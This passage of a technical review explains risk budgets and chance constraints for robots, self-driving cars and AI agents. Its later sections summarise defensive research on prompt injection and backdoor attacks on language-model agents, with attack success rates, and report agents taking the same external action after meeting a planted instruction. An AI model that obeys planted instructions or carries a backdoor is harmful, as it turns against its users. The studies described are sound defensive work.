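Designers can avoid the excess caution by treating the day as one event. The robot breaks the rule on a given day exactly when the largest of the day's twenty errors exceeds the room to spare, so the joint constraint is equivalent to an individual constraint on that largest error. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) describes this conversion in general form. The constraint on the largest error gives 1.70 m for the faulty sensor and 1.99 m for independent sways. But the largest of twenty normal quantities is not normal, so the simple margin formula does not apply. *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates*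 (2026) uses this approach for controllers that plan several steps ahead. It can give a whole sequence of prediction errors a single score and limit that score, instead of setting a separate limit for each step.

### Larger shares where they are worth more

The shares do not have to be equal. Suppose that one of the robot's twenty encounters is in a doorway, where it can keep a distance of at most 1.80 m. The risk there is 0.38%, so an equal share of 0.05% would force a long detour. If the doorway gets 0.4% instead, the other nineteen encounters can share the remaining 0.6%, or about 0.032% each. Their planned distance rises from 1.99 m to 2.03 m, which makes little difference in a wide corridor.

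This method is called risk allocation. The planner chooses the shares δ₁, …, δₙ together with the plan itself, subject to

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ ε.

When shares of the risk can vary smoothly, the best division is usually the one where a little extra risk would save the same amount of time everywhere. If it would save more in one place than another, the planner can save time by moving some risk from the second to the first. Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, split the task into two stages, one that sets the shares and one that finds the best plan for them.

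According to *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees*, treating the shares as variables to be chosen makes the problem intractable in general. The problem is manageable when the rules are linear and the errors are normally distributed, because the safety margin is then a convex function of the share for any share up to 50%.

*On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) points out that even the best division of the risk can leave a plan too cautious. In the faulty sensor example, no matter how the planner divides 1% among twenty encounters, at least one gets 0.05% or less. The robot must plan for at least 1.99 m there, although 1.70 m would be enough at every encounter.

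Unequal shares also protect people unequally. The person in the doorway faces about thirteen times the risk of anyone else, and a joint constraint allows this because it limits only the total risk. If the hospital wants to protect each person as well, it can add an individual limit of, say, 0.1% per encounter, which forces the robot to take the detour.

### The p-Sulu planner

Ono and colleagues built risk allocation into p-Sulu, a planner for aircraft, spacecraft and other vehicles. The user lists places to reach, time windows and areas to avoid, and sets a risk bound for each group of requirements. The planner returns a schedule and a sequence of control commands.

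They explain the idea with a racing car that must keep its risk of hitting a wall below 0.1%. A good driver leaves a narrow margin at the corner, where cutting in shortens the path, and a wide one along the straight, where the extra room doesn't lengthen it. Without obstacles, p-Sulu uses convex optimisation to find the best division of the risk and the best path together. With an obstacle, it also has to search over which side to pass on.

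To measure the benefit, Ono and colleagues simulated a vehicle that crosses a square in ten steps and avoids an obstacle placed at random. They ran 100 versions with a 1% risk bound and estimated the true risk of each plan with a million simulations.

| Method | Average risk | Average cost | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.4 s |
| Optimised shares | 0.96% | 0.666 | 55 s |
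| Counting failures in 100 samples | 12.4% | 0.635 | 42 s |

With equal shares, the planner used only about a forty-fifth of the allowed risk. Most of the waste probably came from steps at which the vehicle was far from the obstacle and did not need its share. When the planner could move those shares to other steps, it used nearly the full 1%, so Boole's inequality itself wasted very little of the allowed risk here. The quantity being minimized was about 8% lower on average than with equal shares, but the plans took far longer to compute. The sampling method reached the lowest values only because it broke the risk bound.

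In a simulated air-taxi flight, each of the passengers' requirements had its own limit on the chance of failure: 10% for using the right runways, 10% for flying over the scenic areas, and 0.01% for avoiding a no-fly zone. Over three scenarios, the planner p-Sulu kept the risk of entering the no-fly zone below 0.003%, compared with 23% to 37% for an earlier planner that ignored uncertainty. The safer flights cost 11% to 14% more.

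The planner assumes normally distributed errors, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of obstacles. It also checks positions only at set times, and in one simulation the straight line between two permitted positions crossed an obstacle. A hospital robot with the same weakness could pass too close to someone between checks without the planner counting a breach.

Engineers still use risk allocation. The controller in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) replaces a joint constraint with individual ones in the same way and sets each one's share of the allowed risk while running.

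### Spending a budget as the day unfolds

The hospital robot cannot predict in the morning how many people it will meet that day. It can start with a risk budget of 1% and subtract the risk of each encounter beforehand, instead of fixing every share in advance. After twelve ordinary encounters at 0.05% each, it has 0.4% left. It could use all of this to go through the narrow doorway, but then it would have to wait for empty corridors on the trip back or ask a nurse for help.

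The robot can't reuse the risk allotted to an encounter when that encounter goes well. If it did, it would start every encounter with the full 1%, and the risk for the day would return to 18.2%. It could avoid running out by using half of the remaining allowed risk each time, but the tenth encounter would then get only about 0.001% and require 2.28 m.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies a running budget to AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Before each step, the software compares estimated tail risk (the harm in the worst outcomes) with the remaining budget. If the estimate is below the budget, the agent continues. If they are equal, the agent takes the step and then stops. If the estimate is higher, the software rejects the step, returns the agent to its previous state and has it try a different action.

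### Charging agents only when they act

Budgeting risk is harder when agents can create other agents. A coding agent asked to repair an online service might create several helpers to find the fault and draft solutions, and each helper might create more. Most work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can't cause the harm in question. Eventually one asks for permission to change the live service.

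Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, proposes a method called Progressive Risk Vesting for such systems. Creating an agent costs computing time but none of the risk budget. When an agent requests an irreversible act, a separate program, the governor, deducts a charge aᵢ before approving it. The charge must be at least as high as the probability of harm given everything known at that moment:

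Pr(Hᵢ | everything known before act i) ≤ aᵢ,

where Hᵢ means that act i causes harm. The charges must also never add up to more than the budget ε, whatever happens. A cancelled request costs nothing, but a second attempt at an approved act requires a new charge.

The proof that the total risk stays within the budget takes three lines:

Pr(harm in any of the first n acts) ≤ Σ Pr(Hᵢ)

= Σ E[Pr(Hᵢ | everything known before act i)]

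≤ E[Σ aᵢ] ≤ ε.

The first line is Boole's inequality. In the second, E is the average over all the situations in which the governor might approve the act, and averaging the probability of harm in each situation gives the overall probability. The third line uses the two conditions on the charges. The argument works for any n, so it also covers a sequence of acts with no fixed end. The acts need not be independent, and nobody needs to know in advance how many agents there will be.

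Wang compared this with charging for every agent when it is created. In a simulation with a 5% risk budget and a 1% charge per agent, charging at creation allowed only five candidates. Charging only for the agent that acted made it worthwhile to compare fourteen, which raised the average value of the result by about 6%.

The condition on the charges is demanding, because each charge has to reflect whatever information was used to choose the act. Suppose that half of the people in the hospital are steady on their feet and pose no risk of a breach, while the other half are unsteady and pose a risk of 0.1%. An estimate of 0.05% for everyone is right on average. If staff then send the robot to a ward where all the patients are unsteady, it deducts 1% for twenty encounters, but the true risk is about 2%. Wang gives a general version of this example, in which a system that selects the riskier half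 of its cases doubles the risk and can repeat the selection each time one agent delegates to another. A score from a trained monitor is therefore not enough by itself. The proof assumes valid charges and does not show how to obtain them.

### Growing trees of agents

Wang also used a simplified model to work out what happens without a budget. Each agent with permission to act has a small, independent probability p of causing harm, and passes its permission on to R new agents on average. The table gives the probability of at least one harm anywhere in the tree of agents when p is 0.5%.

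| New acting agents per acting agent (R) | Probability of any harm |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% |
| 1 | 9.68% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% |

When R is 0.6, the tree dies out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 acting agents, so the total risk is about 2.5 times p. When R is 1, the total risk is roughly proportional to the square root of p, so reducing p a hundredfold reduces the total risk only tenfold. When R is 1.4, the tree has a 51.1% chance of growing forever, and in an endless tree some agent is certain to cause harm eventually. Reducing p from 0.5% to 0.001% therefore leaves the total risk at about 51.1%.

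Only agents with permission to act count towards R. An agent could create three sandboxed helpers and keep R below 1 as long as fewer than a third of them received permission on average. Limiting the depth of the tree removes the 51.1% floor, but doesn't ensure that the risk is acceptable. A shared defect creates another floor. If there is a 2% chance that all the agents have a flaw that is sure to cause harm, the total risk is at least 2% however reliable they are otherwise.

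A budget with valid charges limits the risk for any value of R, because the governor stops approving acts when the budget runs out. Wang's experiments are all synthetic, however, and do not measure the safety of any real system.

### One limit for a whole fleet

An agent can also divide its risk budget among others, as long as the shares don't add up to more than the budget. A hospital with five robots and a daily budget of 1% could give each robot 0.2%. If some robots have harder routes, the hospital could use a market instead. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement* (Ono and Williams, 2009) proposes a market-based planner for several agents. Tâtonnement is an economist's term for finding a price by trial and error. In the hospital, the price of risk would rise until the robots' total demand was no more than 1%. The robot that could save the most time would then get the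 largest share, and the people on its route would bear that risk.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated fifty purchasing agents with no shared limit. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, while their company was willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a supplier's prices jumped, all the agents bought at once. Every order passed its own check, but together the orders exceeded $250,000 in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. The total stayed within $250,000 when there were ten agents and reached 48 times that amount when there were a thousand.

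With a shared budget, the software deducted a cautious estimate of the unrecoverable loss before each purchase and refused any purchase that would exceed the remaining budget. Average losses stayed near 48% of the limit, regardless of the number of agents. The agents could still make all their routine purchases before the price jump, but only 14% of the purchases that the jump prompted.

This budget limits money lost rather than the probability of a breach, which makes it more vulnerable to shared causes. In another test, the price jump also cut the recoverable share of each purchase from 75% to 25%. The software kept deducting the usual amounts from the budget, and losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. Fifty simultaneous breaches count as one event, but losses from fifty purchases add up. A budget of breach probabilities can therefore withstand a shared cause if the probability deducted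 for each act already includes the chance of that cause.

Shared causes are also common in practice. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded agent runs from public benchmarks. When agents encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same external action, even though their tasks differed.

### A joint guarantee from estimated risks

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, use Boole's inequality to monitor an AI system in operation. Their framework attributes the system's risk to three sources (data, hardware and models), sets a limit for each, and estimates the probability that each source will exceed its limit at each of the next T steps. Each of these 3T possible violations has a share of the allowed risk ε. If the shares add up to at most ε and each violation's true probability is within its share, then all three sources stay within their limits for all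 T steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

The software can only estimate risks, so each share must also cover the amount by which an estimate could be too low. For 20 steps and a 1% bound, an equal share is 1%/60 = 0.0167%. If the estimates could be too low by 0.01 percentage points, each estimate must stay below 0.0067%. If they could be too low by 0.1 points, even an estimate of zero would be too high, and the smallest bound the framework could guarantee would be 60 × 0.1% = 6%. Splitting a bound into more parts therefore requires more accurate estimates of each part.

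Banerjee and Raju write that users have to establish this accuracy from data for each system. Their own worked example, an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines, uses made-up numbers.

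## Several rules, unequal harms and cases where no plan meets every bound

A budget of breach probabilities treats all breaches alike. If the hospital forbids the robot to touch anyone, brushing a patient's sleeve and knocking the patient over each count as one breach. A plan with a 1% risk of breach meets a 1% bound whether the risk is of brushing a sleeve or of knocking someone over.

### Measuring how bad a breach is

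Suppose the hospital scores the harm of each trip: 0 for no contact, 1 for a brush and 100 for a fall.

| Plan | Risk of a brush | Risk of a fall | Risk of any breach | Average harm in the worst 1% of trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1 |
| B | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10.9 |
| C | 20% | 0% | 20% | 1 |

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest score that the harm stays at or below with a probability of at least α:

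VaR_α = min{d : Pr(harm ≤ d) ≥ α}.

Plans A and B both have a VaR of 0 at the 99% level, because each has a 99% probability of causing no harm. A chance constraint is a limit on VaR, because the risk of a breach is at most ε exactly when the VaR at level 1 − ε is 0. VaR shows where the bad outcomes begin but not how bad they get, and even at the 99.5% level it is 1 for both plans.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, which the last column gives for α = 99%. For plan B, nine-tenths of those outcomes are brushes and one-tenth are falls, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. Solvers use an equivalent formula that does not require sorting the outcomes:

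CVaR_α = min over b of b + E[max(harm − b, 0)] / (1 − α).

With b = 0, plan B again gives 0.109/0.01 = 10.9. A CVaR limit of 5 would allow plan A and forbid plan B.

The same limit would allow plan C, which brushes against someone on one trip in five. Even a robot that brushed against someone on every trip would have a CVaR of only 1. A hospital that cares about both frequent small harms and rare large ones therefore needs a chance constraint as well as a CVaR limit.

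A chance constraint alone suits a rule that the robot either keeps or breaks, such as not entering a room without consent. CVaR suits harms that vary widely in size, if someone can put them on one scale. Under the scores above, a hundred brushes are as bad as one fall, which many people would reject. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to scoring an injury at −10 and a death at −100, which makes ten injuries as bad as one death.

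CVaR also depends heavily on the rarest events, which are the hardest to estimate. If the risk of a fall in plan B is really 0.2% and the risk of a brush 0.8%, the CVaR nearly doubles to 20.8, while the risk of a breach is still 1%. The hospital can avoid scoring harms by setting a separate chance constraint for each level of severity, such as 1% for any contact and 0.01% for a fall. Plan B would then fail because its risk of a fall is above 0.01%.

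### Ranking the rules

Rules about different things, such as privacy and punctuality, are even harder to put on one scale. A rulebook ranks rules instead of weighing them. Each rule has a violation measure, which is zero when the system complies and rises with the seriousness of the breach. The designer can rank one rule above another, rank them equally, or leave them incomparable, as with the safety of property and of animals. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

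The original rulebooks could judge only what had already happened. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extends them to planning. Each rule gets a risk measure ρ, such as the average, the worst case, VaR or CVaR, and a threshold γ. Only risk above the threshold counts:

excess = max(ρ − γ, 0).

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead, one of whom might step into the road. The top rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians, and its violation measure is the square of the impact speed. Keeping to the lane comes next, followed by traffic flow and passenger comfort, which are incomparable.

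| Plan | Risk of a collision | Impact speed squared | Lane violation | Flow violation | Comfort violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake to a stop | 0% | – | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Move over by 1 m | 0% | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently makes a collision more likely because some pedestrians think that the car is giving way to them.

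Suppose the choice is between keeping speed and braking to a stop. The top rule uses VaR at the 99.9% level and all thresholds are zero, which limits the risk of a collision to 0.1%. Keeping speed just meets this limit, so neither plan has any excess on the top rule. They also tie on lane keeping, so keeping speed wins because it does better on flow and comfort. If the designer tightens the limit to 0.05%, the VaR of keeping speed jumps to 225 and braking wins, however much it delays traffic or jolts the passengers.

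Without a threshold, the top rule would almost always settle the choice, because two plans rarely have exactly the same risk. If the rule compared average violations, keeping speed would score 0.225 and braking 0, so braking would win. Braking would still win if the risk of a collision were one in a billion. With a threshold, all plans with an acceptable risk tie on the top rule, and the lower rules can be used to choose between them.

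*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranks norms without such thresholds. Its benchmark contains 98 simulated dilemmas based on the trolley problem. In one, an agent can let a trolley kill five people, divert it so that it kills three, or push one person into its path. If the norm against personally harming someone ranks above the norm of minimising deaths, the paper's formula gives the two norms weights of 200 and 1. Changing the risk of pushing someone by one percentage point is then worth 2, twice as much as full compliance with the lower norm. But these weights don't preserve the ranking for very small risks. Cutting the risk of pushing from 0.5% to 0.1% is worth only 0.8, so full compliance with the lower norm could outweigh it.

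Wongpiromsarn proves that a risk-aware rulebook orders plans by a preorder, which means that every plan is at least as good as itself, and that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The ranking therefore can't contain a cycle in which each plan is better than the next, although it may leave some pairs of plans unranked. If at least one plan has no excess on any rule, the best plans are exactly those with no excess. These plans all tie, so a designer who wants the fastest has to set a strict threshold for speed or choose among them in a separate step.

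The result also depends on which rules are on the list. Under the 0.05% limit, moving over ranks above braking if the lane rule's threshold allows a deviation of 1 m. Moving over appears free of collisions because the top rule covers only pedestrians. Wongpiromsarn based the example on an incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after steering around someone who had fallen in the road.

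### When every option exceeds a bound

If no plan meets every bound, an ordinary chance-constrained solver reports that the problem is infeasible and returns no plan. The robot still has to choose among its options, which include standing still.

Suppose the robot is carrying urgent medicine when the corridor fills with visitors. It could take a detour through swing doors, where people appear suddenly.

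| Option | Touches someone (bound 0.1%) | Comes within 1 m (bound 1%) | Delivers late (bound 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through | 0.1% | 6% | 2% |
| Stop and wait | 0.05% | 3% | 40% |
| Take the detour | 0.3% | 1% | 4% |

Each option exceeds at least one bound. Stopping, which many designers make the default, is the option least likely to hurt anyone in the corridor, but it leaves a 40% risk that a patient gets the medicine too late. Such a delay would breach a duty to help, such as the one in Asimov's first law.

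Another approach is to accept the smallest excess in order of priority. The solver first finds the smallest s₁ for which some option satisfies

Pr(breach of rule 1) ≤ ε₁ + s₁.

It fixes s₁ at that value, does the same for the second rule, and continues down the list. If the rule against touching someone ranks first, the detour is eliminated because the other two options stay within that rule's bound. If distance ranks second, the robot stops, with an excess of 2 percentage points compared with 5 for driving through. If punctuality ranks second, it drives through. Choosing the option with the smallest total excess would select the detour, at 0.2 points, although it is the option most likely to hit someone.

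If the designer has left distance and punctuality incomparable, the rulebook doesn't determine whether the robot should stop or drive through. The robot could ask a nurse, but the nurse may take several minutes to answer, and until then the robot has in effect chosen to stop. Handing over a decision therefore works only if the robot has an acceptable default in the meantime or foresees the problem early enough to ask in advance.

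### Choosing the least objectionable policy

Kolker and colleagues point out that Svegliato and colleagues' planner returns no policy when none meets its moral constraint. Their own planner picks the policy least open to objection, even if every policy is open to some objection. It automates the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure of hypothetical retrospection, in which decision makers imagine looking back from each possible outcome and ask whether the decision was right, given what they knew when they made it.

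For every outcome of every policy, the software creates an argument that the policy was right. An outcome of a rival policy defeats this argument under a moral theory if two conditions hold:

- The rival outcome is better according to the theory.
- The rival policy was also better in expectation according to the theory.

The second condition separates bad decisions from bad luck. A policy's non-acceptability is the sum, over all the moral theories in use, of the probability that the policy ends in an outcome with a defeated argument. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

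Kolker and colleagues use the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to take it. In the simple version, his next delivery is two hours away and he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour without insulin, so his chance of surviving the wait is 0.4² = 16%. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die.

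Suppose the only theory assigns each death a value of −10. The expected value is then −8.4 for waiting and −5 for taking the insulin. If Hal waits and dies, the objection succeeds, because taking the insulin might have saved him and was better in expectation. Waiting therefore has a non-acceptability of 0.84. If he takes the insulin and both of them die, the objection fails, because waiting was worse in expectation. Taking the insulin has a non-acceptability of 0, so the planner selects it.

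Adding a second theory of equal rank that forbids all stealing reverses the result. Every outcome of taking the insulin is now open to objection, so the non-acceptability of taking it is at least 1, while that of waiting stays at 0.84. Hal would have to wait, although he would probably die. The method counts an objection to a theft as heavily as an objection to a death. Designers can correct this by ranking the theories, since an objection has no effect if a higher-ranked theory favours the policy.

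Kolker and colleagues also tested a larger version with ten-minute steps and a 60% risk of death at each step without insulin. Hal has a 20% chance of being caught on the way to Carla's house. One theory considers only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's.

| Theories | Selected policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla, equal rank | Take the insulin | 0.109 |
| Hal ranked first | Take the insulin | 0 |
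| Carla ranked first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on stealing, equal rank | Take the insulin | 0.237 |

Here the ban does not change the decision, because Hal rarely gets far enough to steal anything. The probability that he avoids arrest and survives two steps is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 12.8%, which matches the rise from 0.109 to 0.237. In another run, under a milder theory, he could take the insulin if he paid for it. He left as much money as he could, which had a 70% chance of covering the cost, and non-acceptability was 0.147.

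The number of possible courses of events can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. The planner also sets no upper limit on risk, so the least objectionable policy can still be very dangerous. A designer could first search for policies that meet every bound and use the planner to compare objections only if no such policy exists.

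### Spreading risk among road users

A self-driving car that moves away from a lorry may come closer to a cyclist, so its path affects both the total risk and who bears it. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner designed to share this risk fairly. It calculates each person's risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate depends on speed, mass, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. It deliberately excludes age and gender.

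The planner generates many possible paths and sorts them into four levels of validity. A path above the "maximum acceptable risk" can't be in the top level, and the planner always chooses from the highest level that contains any paths. It therefore stays behind a cyclist if overtaking is too risky. If no path reaches the top level, the planner can choose one that exceeds the maximum, and it then ignores travel time and comfort and minimises only the cost of risk.

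This maximum applies to probability multiplied by harm, so a 1% chance of a harm of 0.1 counts the same as a 0.1% chance of a harm of 1. A chance constraint with a 0.5% bound, however, would forbid the first and allow the second.

Within a level, the planner adds up costs based on several principles of fairness. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives examples of how three of these principles go wrong when used alone.

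| Principle | What it minimises | A questionable choice it makes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | The average risk | A 50% chance of harm 1 for one person, rather than a 50% chance of harm 0.6 for each of two |
| Equality | Differences in risk between people | Certain harm of 1 for two people, rather than a 10% chance of harm 0.1 for one |
| Maximin | The greatest possible harm, however unlikely | Certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5, rather than a 50% chance of harm 1 for each person |

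A fourth principle gives less weight to risk to people who are responsible for creating it, for instance by breaking traffic rules. This weight never falls to zero, so the car has no reason to endanger them unless doing so benefits someone else.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with its principles weighted equally. They compared it with a selfish planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to others was significantly lower under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. However, the total harm to other road users in the simulated crashes was similar under these two planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in the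 risk model and partly to the small number of crashes. They did not test the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

They also left the maximum acceptable risk and the weights open. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023) made a first attempt to set the maximum by comparing self-driving cars with other means of transport, and found that lower maximums reduced risk in simulation. For the weights, Geisslinger designed an online survey to infer each person's preferences from nine choices between two options.

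Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, responded to the planner in the journal that had published it. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, report the objection that some of the principles were taken out of context and can directly oppose each other. They also criticize the planner for estimating every risk from the car's point of view. The planner may classify cutting in ahead of a slower car as safe, but the slower car's driver has much less warning if the overtaking car comes out of their blind spot.

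Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that also accounts for how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do. They set this uncertainty by hand, since models that predict it are still at an early stage. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared minimising the car's own risk, minimising everyone else's, and minimising the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the car's risk, minimising the average raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only other people's risk gave the worst total risk, because it put the car in significant danger for little extra benefit. The planner trades risk off against progress along the route, so it treats risk as a soft constraint and doesn't cap anyone's risk.

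### Tail-risk budgets for language-model agents

The harm that language-model agents can do also varies widely, from a pointless web search to a leaked password. The running budget in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* therefore counts points of harm instead of breach probabilities. An agent has 20 points for a whole task. Before each step, the software samples 200 possible outputs, scores the harm of each, and averages the worst 5%, with more weight on the highest scores. With equal weights, this average would be the CVaR at the 95% level.

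Fixed rules and a second language model's judgement together determine how many points of the budget each action uses. Under the rules alone, reading an ordinary file uses 0.4 points. Sending something to an outside address uses at least 12 × 1.8 × 1.8 = 38.9 points, nearly twice the whole budget. The 12 is the base value for a critical action, and the two multipliers are for using the network and for the outside recipient. If the software rejects a step and the retries (three, for example) also fail, the agent gives a fixed safe reply and ends the task.

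The experiments measured how often attackers got the agent to do what they wanted. The table gives averages over four language models.

| Attack | No defence | With the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection (malicious text in the request) | 76.9% | 45.2% |
| Indirect prompt injection (malicious text in a tool's output) | 48.6% | 29.7% |
| Backdoor | 85.2% | 35.2% |

When nobody was attacking them, the agents completed 63.6% of tasks with the budget and 61.8% without it. The budget increased computing time to 2.34 times the original, mostly because of the sampling.

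Concentrating on the worst outcomes seems to matter. With GPT-5.2, direct attacks succeeded 48.4% of the time under the full method. When the software averaged over all outcomes instead, they succeeded 77.8% of the time, more often than with no defence (69.8%).

On AgentDojo, another benchmark, the budget lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.5% to 3.9%. The large difference between benchmarks shows that a 20-point budget does not correspond to a fixed probability of harm. To turn the budget into a chance constraint, its designers would have to establish how often agents cause harm at each point total.

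The paper also reports a false positive rate of 36.7% on AgentDojo, defined as the share of harmless cases that the defence wrongly flags as risky. But this figure is exactly 100% minus the share of tasks completed, and the paper lists a rate of 43.3% for an agent with no defence, which can't flag anything. The figure therefore includes tasks that the agent failed for other reasons, and we can't tell from it how often the budget blocked legitimate work.

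## How the bound depends on the model of the environment

The hospital robot passes people at 1.70 m because this distance keeps the risk of breaking the one-metre rule at 1% if their sway follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The calculation is correct, but the 1% limit is not guaranteed for other distributions. If the true standard deviation is 0.45 m, perhaps because many patients on the ward are unsteady, the robot's 0.70 m margin is only 1.56 standard deviations, and the risk is about 6%.

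The shape of the distribution matters as well as its spread. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom looks like a bell curve but has heavier tails, so extreme values are more common. The last column of the table gives the true risk if the designers have the standard deviation right but sway follows this distribution.

| Intended risk | Planned distance | True risk if the standard deviation is 0.45 m | True risk with heavier tails |
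|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.49 m | 14% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 1.70 m | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.93 m | 2.0% | 0.64% |
| 0.01% | 2.12 m | 0.66% | 0.38% |

With heavier tails, the robot is slightly safer than intended at 5%, but at 0.01% the true risk is 38 times the intended risk. A stricter bound depends more on very large sways, which designers have seen least often. The robot would have to plan for 4.85 m to bring the risk down to 0.01% under the heavier-tailed distribution.

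The error also affects a risk budget. When the hospital divided a daily risk of 1% among twenty encounters, each was allowed a risk of 0.05% and had a planned distance of 1.99 m. With heavier tails, the risk of each encounter is 0.54%, and the risk for the day is about 10%.

### Other ways a model can be wrong

A model may treat errors as independent when they share a cause. After hearing nothing in two checks with its microphone, the robot calculated a 0.44% risk that someone was standing behind a curtain. But if the microphone missed someone the first time because they were standing very quietly, it will probably miss them again. In the worst case, the second check gives no new information, and the risk stays at 2.2%, as it was after the first check.

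A model may also leave out an event. Suppose that on 0.5% of passes, someone opens a door beside the robot and steps out within a metre of it. The true risk at 1.70 m is then about 1.5%, and no planned distance brings it below 0.5%. A stricter bound does not help, because the planner still accounts only for sway. *Distributionally Robust Surrogate Optimal Control for High-Dimensional Systems* (2021) similarly argues that when a model is built from recorded data, tightening the risk level prepares a system only for the range of outcomes already in the record.

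Even a good model can go out of date. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car among pedestrians whose behaviour changes with traffic density, visibility and social norms. A guarantee based on data from one environment fails when the car drives in another. If the change is small, the increase in risk is limited. For example, if no event's probability changes by more than 2 percentage points, a 1% risk can rise to at most 3%. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a theorem of this kind for a robot's safety warnings.

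Prediction software often gives inaccurate probabilities. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) tested several programs on recordings of real pedestrians. For each future moment, the programs mark out regions that should contain the person with a stated probability. The 99% regions of one program, Social-LSTM, contained the person only 89% of the time on average, and only 82% of the time in one of the four scenes. A robot that assumed a 1% risk of the person being outside such a region would face a risk of 11% on average, and 18% in that scene. Retraining the program to match its stated probabilities to the actual results raised the average from 89% to 94%.

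The gap between stated and actual probabilities was wider in unfamiliar scenes. For another program, it averaged 11 percentage points when the program was trained and tested on the same scene, and 20 points when it was trained on the other three scenes. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also placed a simulated robot in the recorded crowds. In the densest scene, better-calibrated predictions from one program reduced the share of runs with a collision from 29% to 15%. Smaller improvements in calibration did not reliably reduce collisions, and in one case the share of runs with a collision rose from 9% to 16%.

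Overstating uncertainty can lower the calculated risk and let a dangerous plan satisfy the bound. Suppose the robot touches a person if its centre comes within 0.5 m of theirs, and it plans to drive straight through the point where it expects them to be. If its estimate of their position has a standard deviation of 0.3 m in each direction, the calculated risk is 75%. With a standard deviation of 4 m, the person could be almost anywhere in the hall, so the calculated risk is only 0.8% and the same plan satisfies a 1% bound.

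Serfling and colleagues observed this effect, known as probability dilution, in their simulated corridor. In the densest crowd, they tested a robot that already overstated its uncertainty about people. When it also overstated its uncertainty about its own position, its average risk estimate halved, it drove faster, and its success rate fell from 95% to 67%.

### When people react to the robot

All these errors would exist even if people ignored the robot, but people also react to what it does. Suppose that 2% of the people waiting in a doorway step out in front of the robot at its normal speed, and it comes within a metre of half of them. The risk is 1%. The designers calculate that at half speed it would come within a metre of only a fifth of those who step out, which would lower the risk to 0.4%. But people take the slower speed as a sign that the robot is giving way, and 20% of them now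 step out. The risk at half speed is therefore 20% × 1/5 = 4%. The designers' estimate was too low because it assumed that people would step out as rarely as they did at the normal speed.

Experiments with vehicles show how strong this response can be. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), 92% of participants let an automated vehicle pass first if it did not yield. If it yielded, over 90% started to cross in front of it once it had stopped or nearly stopped. Data in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) show that people start crossing earlier when a vehicle brakes earlier and stops farther away. The type of vehicle may matter too. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites an Australian survey of 493 people, who were more willing to cross in front of automated vehicles than in front of human-driven ones.

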